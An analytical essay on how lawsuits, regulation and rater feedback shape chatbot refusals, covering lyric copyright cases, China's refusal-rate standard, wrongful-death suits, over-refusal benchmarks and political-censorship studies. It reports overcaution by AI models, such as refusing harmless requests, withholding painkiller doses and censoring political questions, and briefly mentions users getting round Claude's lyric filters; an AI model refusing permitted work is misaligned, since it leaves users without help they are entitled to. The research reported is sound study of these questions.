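In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee declined to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued, partly because the publishers hadn't shown irreparable harm, as Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* reports. In October she ruled that the guardrails could count against the company. The publishers alleged that Anthropic knew of specific infringements because it received a notice whenever a guardrail caught a request for their lyrics. The US District Court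 for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) accepts this as a plausible basis for inferring knowledge. A judge must treat such allegations as true at that stage of a case, and Anthropic denies them.

That ruling weakens the assumption that refusing a request carries no liability, since the software that blocks the request may also create evidence for a plaintiff. Removing the guardrails would hardly be safer, because a company can also be liable for profiting from infringement it could have stopped. A model trained to refuse need not send anyone a notice when it does, so developers might conceivably come to prefer training to filters. Nothing in the case shows that Anthropic has chosen training for this reason.

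By late 2026, Anthropic and the music publishers were arguing over how much Claude's guardrails matter. Based on a sample of five million conversations, Anthropic claimed that the publishers or their agents had made more than 83% of the requests that led Claude to reproduce the disputed lyrics, often by trying to get round its filters, according to Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026). The publishers' lawyer focused instead on requests for new, "synthetic" lyrics, telling the court that Claude had received nearly 120,000 of them in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. If a court decided that new lyrics also harm the market for the old ones, a developer might have a reason to refuse much more than verbatim copying.

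Judge Lee did not rule at the hearing on 21 October. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Five days later, a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend their complaint (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

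National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and other copyright owners, over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is Anthropic's largest copyright bill, but it had little to do with what Claude writes, and it doesn't release claims about the output of Anthropic's models. A payment of that size gives a developer a strong reason to watch where it gets its text, without giving raters any new reason to prefer a refusal.

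### A defamation settlement and a purchasing rule

Meta's settlement of a lawsuit gave Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, a role advising the company on AI. Starbuck sued for $5 million in April 2025 because Meta's chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that the two sides settled that August, and that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing both false statements and "ideological and political bias". He would work with the Product Policy team, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Meta declined to disclose any financial terms or say whether it was paying him for the advice.

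The remedy was much broader than the complaint. A chatbot that invents a crime has made a factual error, which can be corrected without taking a political position. But the settlement gave one man with a strong legal claim input on political bias in a product that, by Meta's count, a billion people used each month. He fits none of Coyne's roles for a rater very well. Meta did not choose him to extend its designers' judgement or as part of a representative sample, and a single activist is weak evidence of what a community thinks.

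In their joint statement, Meta and Starbuck claimed "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since they had begun talking, but they described no change to data, guidelines or reward models, so it is unclear how much effect his advice had. Meta had also been moving to the right since January, when it promoted a prominent Republican to run its policy work and dropped its outside fact-checkers. It may have wanted similar advice even without the lawsuit, though perhaps from someone else.

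The US government also applied pressure as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, barring agencies from buying AI systems "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas such as critical race theory", as quoted by Duffy. The order calls for language models that put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first and stay neutral on ideology. The White House budget office issued guidance in December on putting these requirements into contracts.

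The order creates no liability to users and doesn't bind companies that don't sell to the government. In the formula, it changes the developer's gain from a given kind of answer but not the cost of claims. A vendor could write a separate system prompt for federal customers, though it might find it cheaper to train one model for everybody. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so it may increase openness more than it changes the content of ratings. It is weak evidence that government preferences have entered anyone's preference data.

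### China's required refusal rates

China regulates refusals much more directly. Its security standard for generative AI services, which a national technical committee issued in 2024, has developers keep two banks of test questions, with at least 500 that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

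The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The questions a model is expected to answer must also cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass the test by making the model refuse everything that sounds political. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025.

The 2024 text also covers training. Developers must treat safety as one of the main considerations when they evaluate a model's answers during training, and a reviewer must approve data that workers have labelled for safety. A Chinese rater who prefers a frank answer on a forbidden subject therefore works under a rule that the state has written fairly directly. Developers can also reach the required rates by adding filters, so the rates alone don't prove that the refusals come from ratings.

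Unlike ordinary liability, the Chinese test counts a needless refusal as a failure. In the painkiller example, a developer would gain nothing from a refusal if the question were in the test's bank of questions that the model should answer. This safeguard covers only the subjects that officials and developers include in the bank, but American law has almost no similar protection for users.

### Lawsuits over deaths

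Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have brought the most serious claims. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discussed methods with him. More families sued OpenAI that November. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had caused her son's death.

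Both companies changed their products after being sued. Character.AI announced new protections for minors when Garcia filed her case, including changes to its models, and a year later it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. Age limits and parental controls are good evidence of what a company fears, but they don't require new preference data, so they aren't evidence about its ratings.

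In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped to improve ChatGPT's handling of distress, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the safety of replies from different models. This shifted the source of judgements from general raters towards people with relevant expertise. The report came two months after the Raine family filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, but the company had already described work with physicians on such conversations earlier that August, before the family sued. The lawsuit may have speeded up or enlarged a project that the company wanted for other reasons, including preventing users' deaths.

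These cases also show that plaintiffs can attack a written rule for being too permissive. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one that told ChatGPT to stay in them. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Some clinicians would defend an instruction to keep talking, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person alone. But a developer's lawyers would have to consider how each version would sound in court, where a refusal is usually easier to defend. Similar lawsuits may have prompted OpenAI's rules against flattery in Project Lily.

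### Legal exposure in the written specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge their legal exposure in their behaviour specifications. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its conduct could cause the company, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing, advising or helping people. OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its general goals, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm.

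Anthropic uses its constitution to generate and rank training examples, so this passage brings legal risk-avoidance into the training signal. An AI grader applying it could mark down a reply because the reply might get Anthropic sued. How often that happens is unknown. The passage is one consideration in a very long text, which also describes needless caution as a real drawback and says advice should come from care rather than defensiveness. A grader that weighed all of this might well prefer a reply that states the dose.

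The Model Spec also contains instructions based on legal categories. On medical, legal and financial questions, the assistant is supposed to give useful information "without providing regulated advice", a phrase that makes sense only in terms of professional licensing. In one example, the assistant declines to reproduce a song's lyrics and offers a summary instead, much as Claude did in 2023. Two competitors facing the same copyright law have arrived at nearly the same behaviour, which is hard to attribute to the tastes of two separate groups of raters.

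Neither document shows which legal risk the company has in mind for a given rule, or what the company would have written without that risk. The passages establish that legal exposure is a factor in training, but they leave the person or model interpreting them to decide how much weight it gets.

### Whether the law represents the public

A developer might answer that a model shaped by law is shaped by the public. In a democracy, voters can remove the legislators who make statutes, but nobody elects the raters whom a data vendor recruits. A statute also binds a company whether or not it consents, while raters in Coyne's authority role could probably bind it only with its consent.

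Liability can also protect people whom preference data omits. For example, a parent might prefer an answer about painkillers without warnings, but a court would hear a claim on the child's behalf. If fear of that claim leads the developer to insist on a warning, legal risk-avoidance has corrected a fault that neither pooling preferences nor personalising the model would fix.

This defence works best when a legislature has considered the behaviour in question and the developer simply obeys, which isn't the case in most of the American examples. Douek's point about unsettled law also applies to copyright. The Straits Times notes that in 2025 one Californian judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and that two days later another ruled for Meta but warned that such training would often be unlawful. A company that writes a rule while the law is unsettled is acting on its lawyers'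 forecast, which will tend towards caution because they are paid to avoid losses.

Companies also respond to whoever can sue. Large music publishers can afford years of litigation, and more of them have joined in. Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, reports a new case over "tens of thousands" of songs. Starbuck had a false accusation to sue over and a large audience. Someone who asked about a safe dose, got no answer and spent a night in avoidable pain would find it very hard to bring a claim, and the legal fees would exceed any award. Over-refusal harms many people, but each loses too little to make suing worthwhile, so they have little influence on companies through the courts.

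Settlements don't necessarily add much public judgement either. Meta and Starbuck agreed on his advisory role between themselves. The authors' settlement with Anthropic was more open. A judge considered objections, and by April 2026 claims had come in for 91.3% of the eligible works, with only 350 valid requests to opt out. But the people with a say were copyright owners, and no one in the case represented Claude's users.

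Developers also try to influence the statutes. *Meta tries to limit liabilities in child harm cases* (Hutchinson, June 2026), citing Politico, reported that Meta was lobbying California legislators to protect itself from a bill that could fine companies up to $1 million per child. Lobbying is a normal part of lawmaking, and parents' groups do it too. But if Meta succeeds, a chatbot that complies with the resulting statute will partly reflect Meta's preferences.

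It is also unclear which public the law would represent. A chatbot available worldwide may apply one country's law everywhere, for example by refusing a user in Manila because of a Californian court order. China's government has the most precise rules on refusals, and voters cannot remove it. Under its standard, though, a refusal can be wrong. A democratic legislature could recognise this for the painkiller question by protecting developers from claims over accurately stated doses. That would bring the developer's 50-cent risk down towards the two cents it earns, and might make the $3 answer worth giving.

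## Whether refusals and disclaimers reveal legal caution

Legal records sometimes state a company's reasons, but they cover few rules and few companies. Anyone can test a chatbot's behaviour, so researchers have counted refusals and disclaimers across many models. Because several motives can produce the same behaviour, a refusal shifts the odds between two explanations only by the ratio of how likely each one makes it:

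$$\frac{P(\text{legal}\mid\text{refusal})}{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{refusal})}=\frac{P(\text{legal})}{P(\text{harm})}\times\frac{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{legal})}{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harm})}$$

A developer may make its model cautious for legal reasons, because it fears lawsuits or regulators, or to prevent harm to people. Suppose a developer that fears lawsuits would have its model refer 90% of questions about painkillers to a pharmacist, and one that fears only overdoses would have it refer 75%. A referral would then multiply the odds of legal caution by 1.2, raising its probability from 50% to about 55%. With hypothetical rates of 60% and 5% instead, the probability would rise from 50% to 92%.

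Three tests look for behaviour that separates the motives this sharply. One compares requests for which legal exposure and harm come apart. Song lyrics can bring a lawsuit without injuring the user, while bad advice about quitting a job can ruin someone who would have little chance of suing. Another test checks whether behaviour changes after a lawsuit or a new law, and the last compares jurisdictions. The main explanations predict different results:

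| Explanation | Where exposure and harm come apart | After a legal event | Between jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal caution | Refusals follow exposure | They change in the area concerned | They follow local law |
| Harm prevention | They follow danger | They change if the case reveals a new danger | They are the same for the same danger |
| Reputation | They follow likely embarrassment | They change if the press takes an interest | They follow local opinion |
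| Raters' taste | They follow what raters dislike | They stay the same until new ratings arrive | They follow where the raters come from |
| A reward model that generalises too far | They follow resemblance to refused requests | They may spread to unrelated requests | They follow the training data |

### The decline of the medical disclaimer

Disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" have nearly disappeared from language models' answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to each of 17 models, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the model they dated to 2022 and 0.97% of answers from the models of 2025. Legally cautious developers ought to have kept the disclaimers, because including them has almost no downside.

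Disclaimers became less common, but less steadily than the yearly averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average fell from 12.4% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2024, but most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, included one in 2.5%. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

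Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. A model that replaced its disclaimers with advice to see a pharmacist would therefore look less cautious in this study. The researchers also used the models' APIs, the interfaces other software uses to send requests, so they would have missed a warning printed below the chat box or in the terms of use.

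Legal caution also doesn't explain well which subjects drew disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about the safety of medicines. Across all the models, medicines had the lowest rate of the five subjects, 2.5%, although a wrong dose is an obvious basis for a legal claim. Raters' preference for gentleness on emotional subjects or a developer's fear of bad publicity about vulnerable users could explain the pattern. With medical images, models gave more disclaimers when the scan showed something dangerous. That fits harm prevention, but it also fits legal caution, because a missed cancer carries more legal risk than a misread healthy scan.

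Greater accuracy may explain some of the decline. Among the models that interpreted images, those that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Newer models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that accuracy caused the change. Even if it did, legal caution could still be involved, since a more accurate model gives fewer people a reason to sue. User demand and competition are also plausible explanations, because people tire of boilerplate and can switch to a chatbot that leaves it out. Sharma and colleagues did not test these explanations and say that they cannot attribute the decline to particular design changes.

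The study is strong evidence against the idea that legal caution always grows. It is weaker evidence about how developers respond to lawsuits, because the researchers finished testing in April 2025, four months before the Raine family sued OpenAI.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal benchmarks also test for excessive caution. Röttger and colleagues' XSTest, an early example, contains ten types of safe prompts that a model might mistake for dangerous ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends it to 12 types and 580 prompts, marks the words likely to trigger a refusal, and separates full refusals from partial ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that models might wrongly refuse, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to check that models still refuse those. The paper tests 32 models.

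These benchmarks are better at detecting a reward model that generalises too far than at detecting legal caution. A chatbot that won't explain how to "kill" a Linux process has reacted to the word, since the answer carries no legal risk. A model could also answer every such prompt and still refuse to interpret a lease because practising law requires a licence. A test for legal caution would need pairs of questions with the same stakes for the user but different legal risk for the developer. For example, it could ask whether a landlord may keep a $1,000 deposit, and whether to lend $1,000 to an unreliable friend. A bad answer to either question could cost the user $1,000, but only an answer to the first resembles regulated legal advice.

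Recent refusal rates are low, at least on social and political subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5 from July to September 2025. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4%.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower set of requests, for help with lawful, non-violent political activity such as organising a petition. Its four American models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused none of the 288 requests about democracies, which used cities such as Washington and Atlanta. Neither study measured refusals on medicine, law or copyright, where American developers face more obvious legal claims, so song lyrics are still the clearest American example of refusals that follow legal exposure.

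### OpenAI's move from refusals to partial answers

A falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become less cautious. In August 2025, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described how OpenAI had changed the safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method judges the answer, with a reward of

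$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A model can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a reasoned refusal. Take a request for the exact electrical values needed to ignite fireworks at a distance. With invented scores, the method works like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
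|---|---|---|---|
| All the values | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and a circuit template without numbers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The fireworks example comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which its older model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Both versions asked for the same information, so neither the danger nor OpenAI's legal exposure can explain the difference. The refusal depended on the wording, as it would if training had taught the model to recognise suspicious requests.

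GPT-5 withheld the numbers even in response to the neutral version of the prompt. It told the user to comply with fire regulations and work under a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered a template. The reward for safe alternatives would be enough to produce this reply, even though it reads as if a lawyer wrote it. The same reward could produce a referral to a pharmacist without any instruction about liability.

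Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to requests whose purpose is unclear and don't mention lawsuits. OpenAI's revised policy on crime forbids answers that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A company could adopt that standard to prevent harm, to avoid accusations of assisting a crime, or both.

The researchers also compared two versions of one model that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained on refusals. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. These preferences gave OpenAI a commercial reason for the change, whether or not it also had a legal one. The prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so the results don't show how the new training affects ordinary medical or legal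 advice.

Partial answers make refusal counts harder to interpret. GPT-5's low refusal rate in 2025 may partly reflect replies that withheld the important details without refusing outright. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. An audit that counts only refusals would rate a model that made this change as more open, even if users still didn't get what they asked for.

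### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users found that certain names made ChatGPT fail. 404 Media reported that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt produced an error and ended the chat. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

ChatGPT had falsely accused at least two of these people. According to TechSpot, it said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower. He threatened to sue in 2023. ChatGPT also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor. A chatbot can falsely accuse almost anyone of a crime, so a developer concerned only with the harm of false accusations would have little reason to block just a few names. Hood's threat to sue better explains why his name was blocked.

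The timing is also consistent with legal caution. In a comment on Techdirt's article, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023, after a settlement with Hood. He says it is meant to stop ChatGPT inventing facts about people. The article itself treats the reasons as speculation, though its headline suggests that OpenAI was avoiding "nuisance threats". A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database says OpenAI's filters are supposed to prevent both embarrassment and legal trouble. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI would not explain the blocks, and that users theorized the block on "David Mayer" came from a request under European data-protection law. OpenAI soon unblocked that name but left the other five blocked.

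Willison (2024) points out that the blocks affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's API, so they came from a filter rather than from training. Raters therefore had nothing to do with them, whatever the motive. The episode is decent evidence of legal caution at OpenAI, but it doesn't indicate that this caution entered its preference data.

### Political refusals in China and elsewhere

China allows the strongest comparison between legal regimes, because its rules on political content are explicit and its developers compete with foreign ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. With prompts in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates were about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. The American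 models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain why Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. If it did, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu take this as evidence that weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain the refusals. It is less useful against the training-data explanation, because decades of censorship have specifically removed sensitive material from the Chinese internet.

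ChatGLM, which had a low refusal rate, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Pan and Xu tested a version released before China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, while the other Chinese models came out afterwards. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, which might have made its developers more permissive. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

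Liu and colleagues used three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

| Setting of the same request | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
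| Fictional country | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but referred a user with the same petition in a Chinese city to official channels. The Canadian answer shows that the model could explain how to organise a petition, so neither a lack of information nor a general tendency to refuse can explain the difference.

The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. This difference fits a state's worry about any independent organising better than it fits a concern a developer might have for users, since organising a petition could bring a Chinese user to the attention of the police. Concern for reputation with the Chinese authorities would produce the same pattern, but reputation and legal exposure are hard to separate where a regulator can shut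 a service down.

Two results complicate the legal explanation. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although no American law requires it. They may have learned from their training text that Chinese politics is dangerous, or their developers may want to protect users there. Chinese models' refusal rates for China and other places differed much less when the prompts were in Chinese, the language that matters most to China's regulator. This is partly because the models deflected more political requests in Chinese (23%, compared with 2% in English), but counting deflections as refusals did not remove the difference between languages.

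A simple comparison of national averages is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models refused harmful political requests more often than American models did, beyond any difference on other harmful requests. They estimated a gap of 18.4 percentage points, but about a quarter of all possible ways of reassigning the nationality labels among the models gave a gap at least as large. The gap disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

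### Filters, training and pretraining

Even if Chinese law causes these refusals, it might not do so through ratings. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to separate the mechanisms by asking 14 models about 2,371 political figures. They attributed error messages and identical stock refusals to filters, and refusals in varied wording to training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, often gave stock refusals, but every model also gave refusals in varied wording.

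Filters matter outside China and Russia too. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused most often when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are imperfect. Some refusals in varied wording only meant the model did not recognise the person, and a trained model could learn to repeat a stock sentence.

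DeepSeek's R1 gives a clearer view because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the company's filters. In the official app, separate software interrupts or overwrites replies on sensitive subjects, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The API also has a filter, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

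R1 still censors its replies when the filters are removed. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China, which a count of refusals would miss. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same prompts. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored. But in 66 of 96 sensitive categories, R1 also censored every new question they wrote. A later stage of training therefore probably added much of the behaviour, though not necessarily through ratings.

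Naseh and colleagues also showed that training a model to censor one subject can easily lead it to censor others. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it began censoring other sensitive subjects too. The same effect may explain why DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Similarly, training a model on a lawyer's narrow rule about prescription drugs could make it refuse questions about vitamins, which the lawyer never considered.

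Pretraining also affects how models answer politically sensitive questions. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when users write in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship in every model it covers. A government can therefore influence a foreign chatbot through its training text, even if the developer has no legal duty to that government and the raters have never seen the government's rules.

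### How far behaviour can identify a motive

A model's behaviour is most useful for ruling out explanations. Kimi helped with a Canadian petition, which rules out inability, and OpenAI's API worked normally, which rules out training as the cause of the name blocks. Neither observation shows who made the rule or why.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If a company applies the strictest country's law everywhere, its model's refusals will not differ between jurisdictions, and if it became cautious before anyone sued, they will not change after a lawsuit. A steady refusal to give the dose of a painkiller in every country therefore does not show whether the company is legally cautious.

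Behaviour alone is strong evidence that Chinese political controls influence Chinese models, because refusals differ across a border even when the request is the same. It is only weak evidence that American liability law explains medical caution. Researchers could test that explanation by adapting Liu and colleagues' method to ask an unfiltered model the same question about painkillers on behalf of users in places with similar medicines and health care but different liability laws. If the model withheld the dose only where patients can easily sue, harm prevention would be a poor explanation. The researchers would still need the developer's documents to learn whether the difference came from a lawyer's instruction or from training text in which Americans sue more often.

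## Trials of broader and more representative feedback

Developers can choose in advance whose preferences to collect, although it is hard to tell from a finished chatbot whose preferences shaped it. Researchers and companies have tried to include more of the public by recruiting a wider range of people to rate answers and by letting the public help write the rules that raters or AI graders apply.

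Recruiting representative raters and letting the public vote on the guidelines can each fail without the other. If the guidelines forbid medical advice, even a perfectly representative group of raters will have to mark down an answer that gives the maximum dose of a painkiller. A public vote could remove the ban, but the developer's usual raters, or an AI grader, would then decide how the new rule applies to each answer.

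### PRISM and its 1,500 raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. The researchers recruited the participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate. Everyone had to speak English, and the full group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

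The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people around them would disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. Participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their ratings should reflect their own preferences more closely than ratings made under a developer's rules would.

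In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values. On average, they rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100, but their answers varied widely.

Participants' favourite models depended partly on where they lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The open model Zephyr-7B also did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. But rankings varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain some of the regional differences.

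Participants were free to reward refusals, but they gave clearly lower ratings to answers in which a model refused to engage. They also marked down phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though less severely. This is evidence against the view that models refuse contested subjects because raters like refusals. The evidence is modest, because refusals, length and formatting together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

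Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples of participants, used each sample's average ratings to pick one of the 21 models, and measured how much other people liked it. Small samples were more likely to pick a poor model. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the American population better on average than models chosen by representative groups of the same size, but they suited non-white people worse.

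In the American sample, people rated the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others. Even a perfectly representative panel would therefore choose a model that was most people's second choice or worse.

The experiment compared finished models and didn't train a new one. Kirk and colleagues published the ratings for others to use, but developers can ignore them. The researchers also call this kind of participation "thin" because the people who supply feedback rarely share in the profits.

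### When the answers on offer are too alike

Raters can express a difference in values only if the answers they compare differ in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Meta, found that the answers usually don't differ in this way.

Researchers used the polling company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

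Most of the contrasts followed two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both scales. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how many people are content with what models already write.

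This similarity among candidate replies limits what a model can learn from raters. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith. But if all the candidate replies are secular, hiring more religious raters won't help, because they will pick the best-written reply and the preference data won't reflect their religion.

Developers usually produce candidate answers by having a model respond to the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

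As a remedy, the researchers ask one model to write all four answers at once and tell it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling* because writing one kind of answer makes the model less likely to write another like it. The method raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

To test the effect on training, the researchers had GPT-4o pick whichever candidate response to PRISM's prompts better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned Llama models on those picks. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. With the new candidates, they did so about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, this is good evidence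 about what models can learn from a dataset, but not about whether people in any country would prefer the resulting chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see disagreement directly. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

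The remedy still depends on how the model varies its answers, and four in ten of the new sets contained no traditional answer. A model with a strong tendency to withhold medical advice might also write four referrals to a pharmacist that differ only in wording.

Google DeepMind's STELA project, which Bergman and colleagues described in 2024, used group discussions instead of individual ratings. The researchers discussed language model outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to learn what those communities wanted from the models. People in a discussion can explain a reaction, hear an argument against it and change their minds, which slider ratings don't capture. The project studied the groups' priorities but did not train a model, so it was up to DeepMind whether to act on the findings.

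### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on rules from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first model trained this way.

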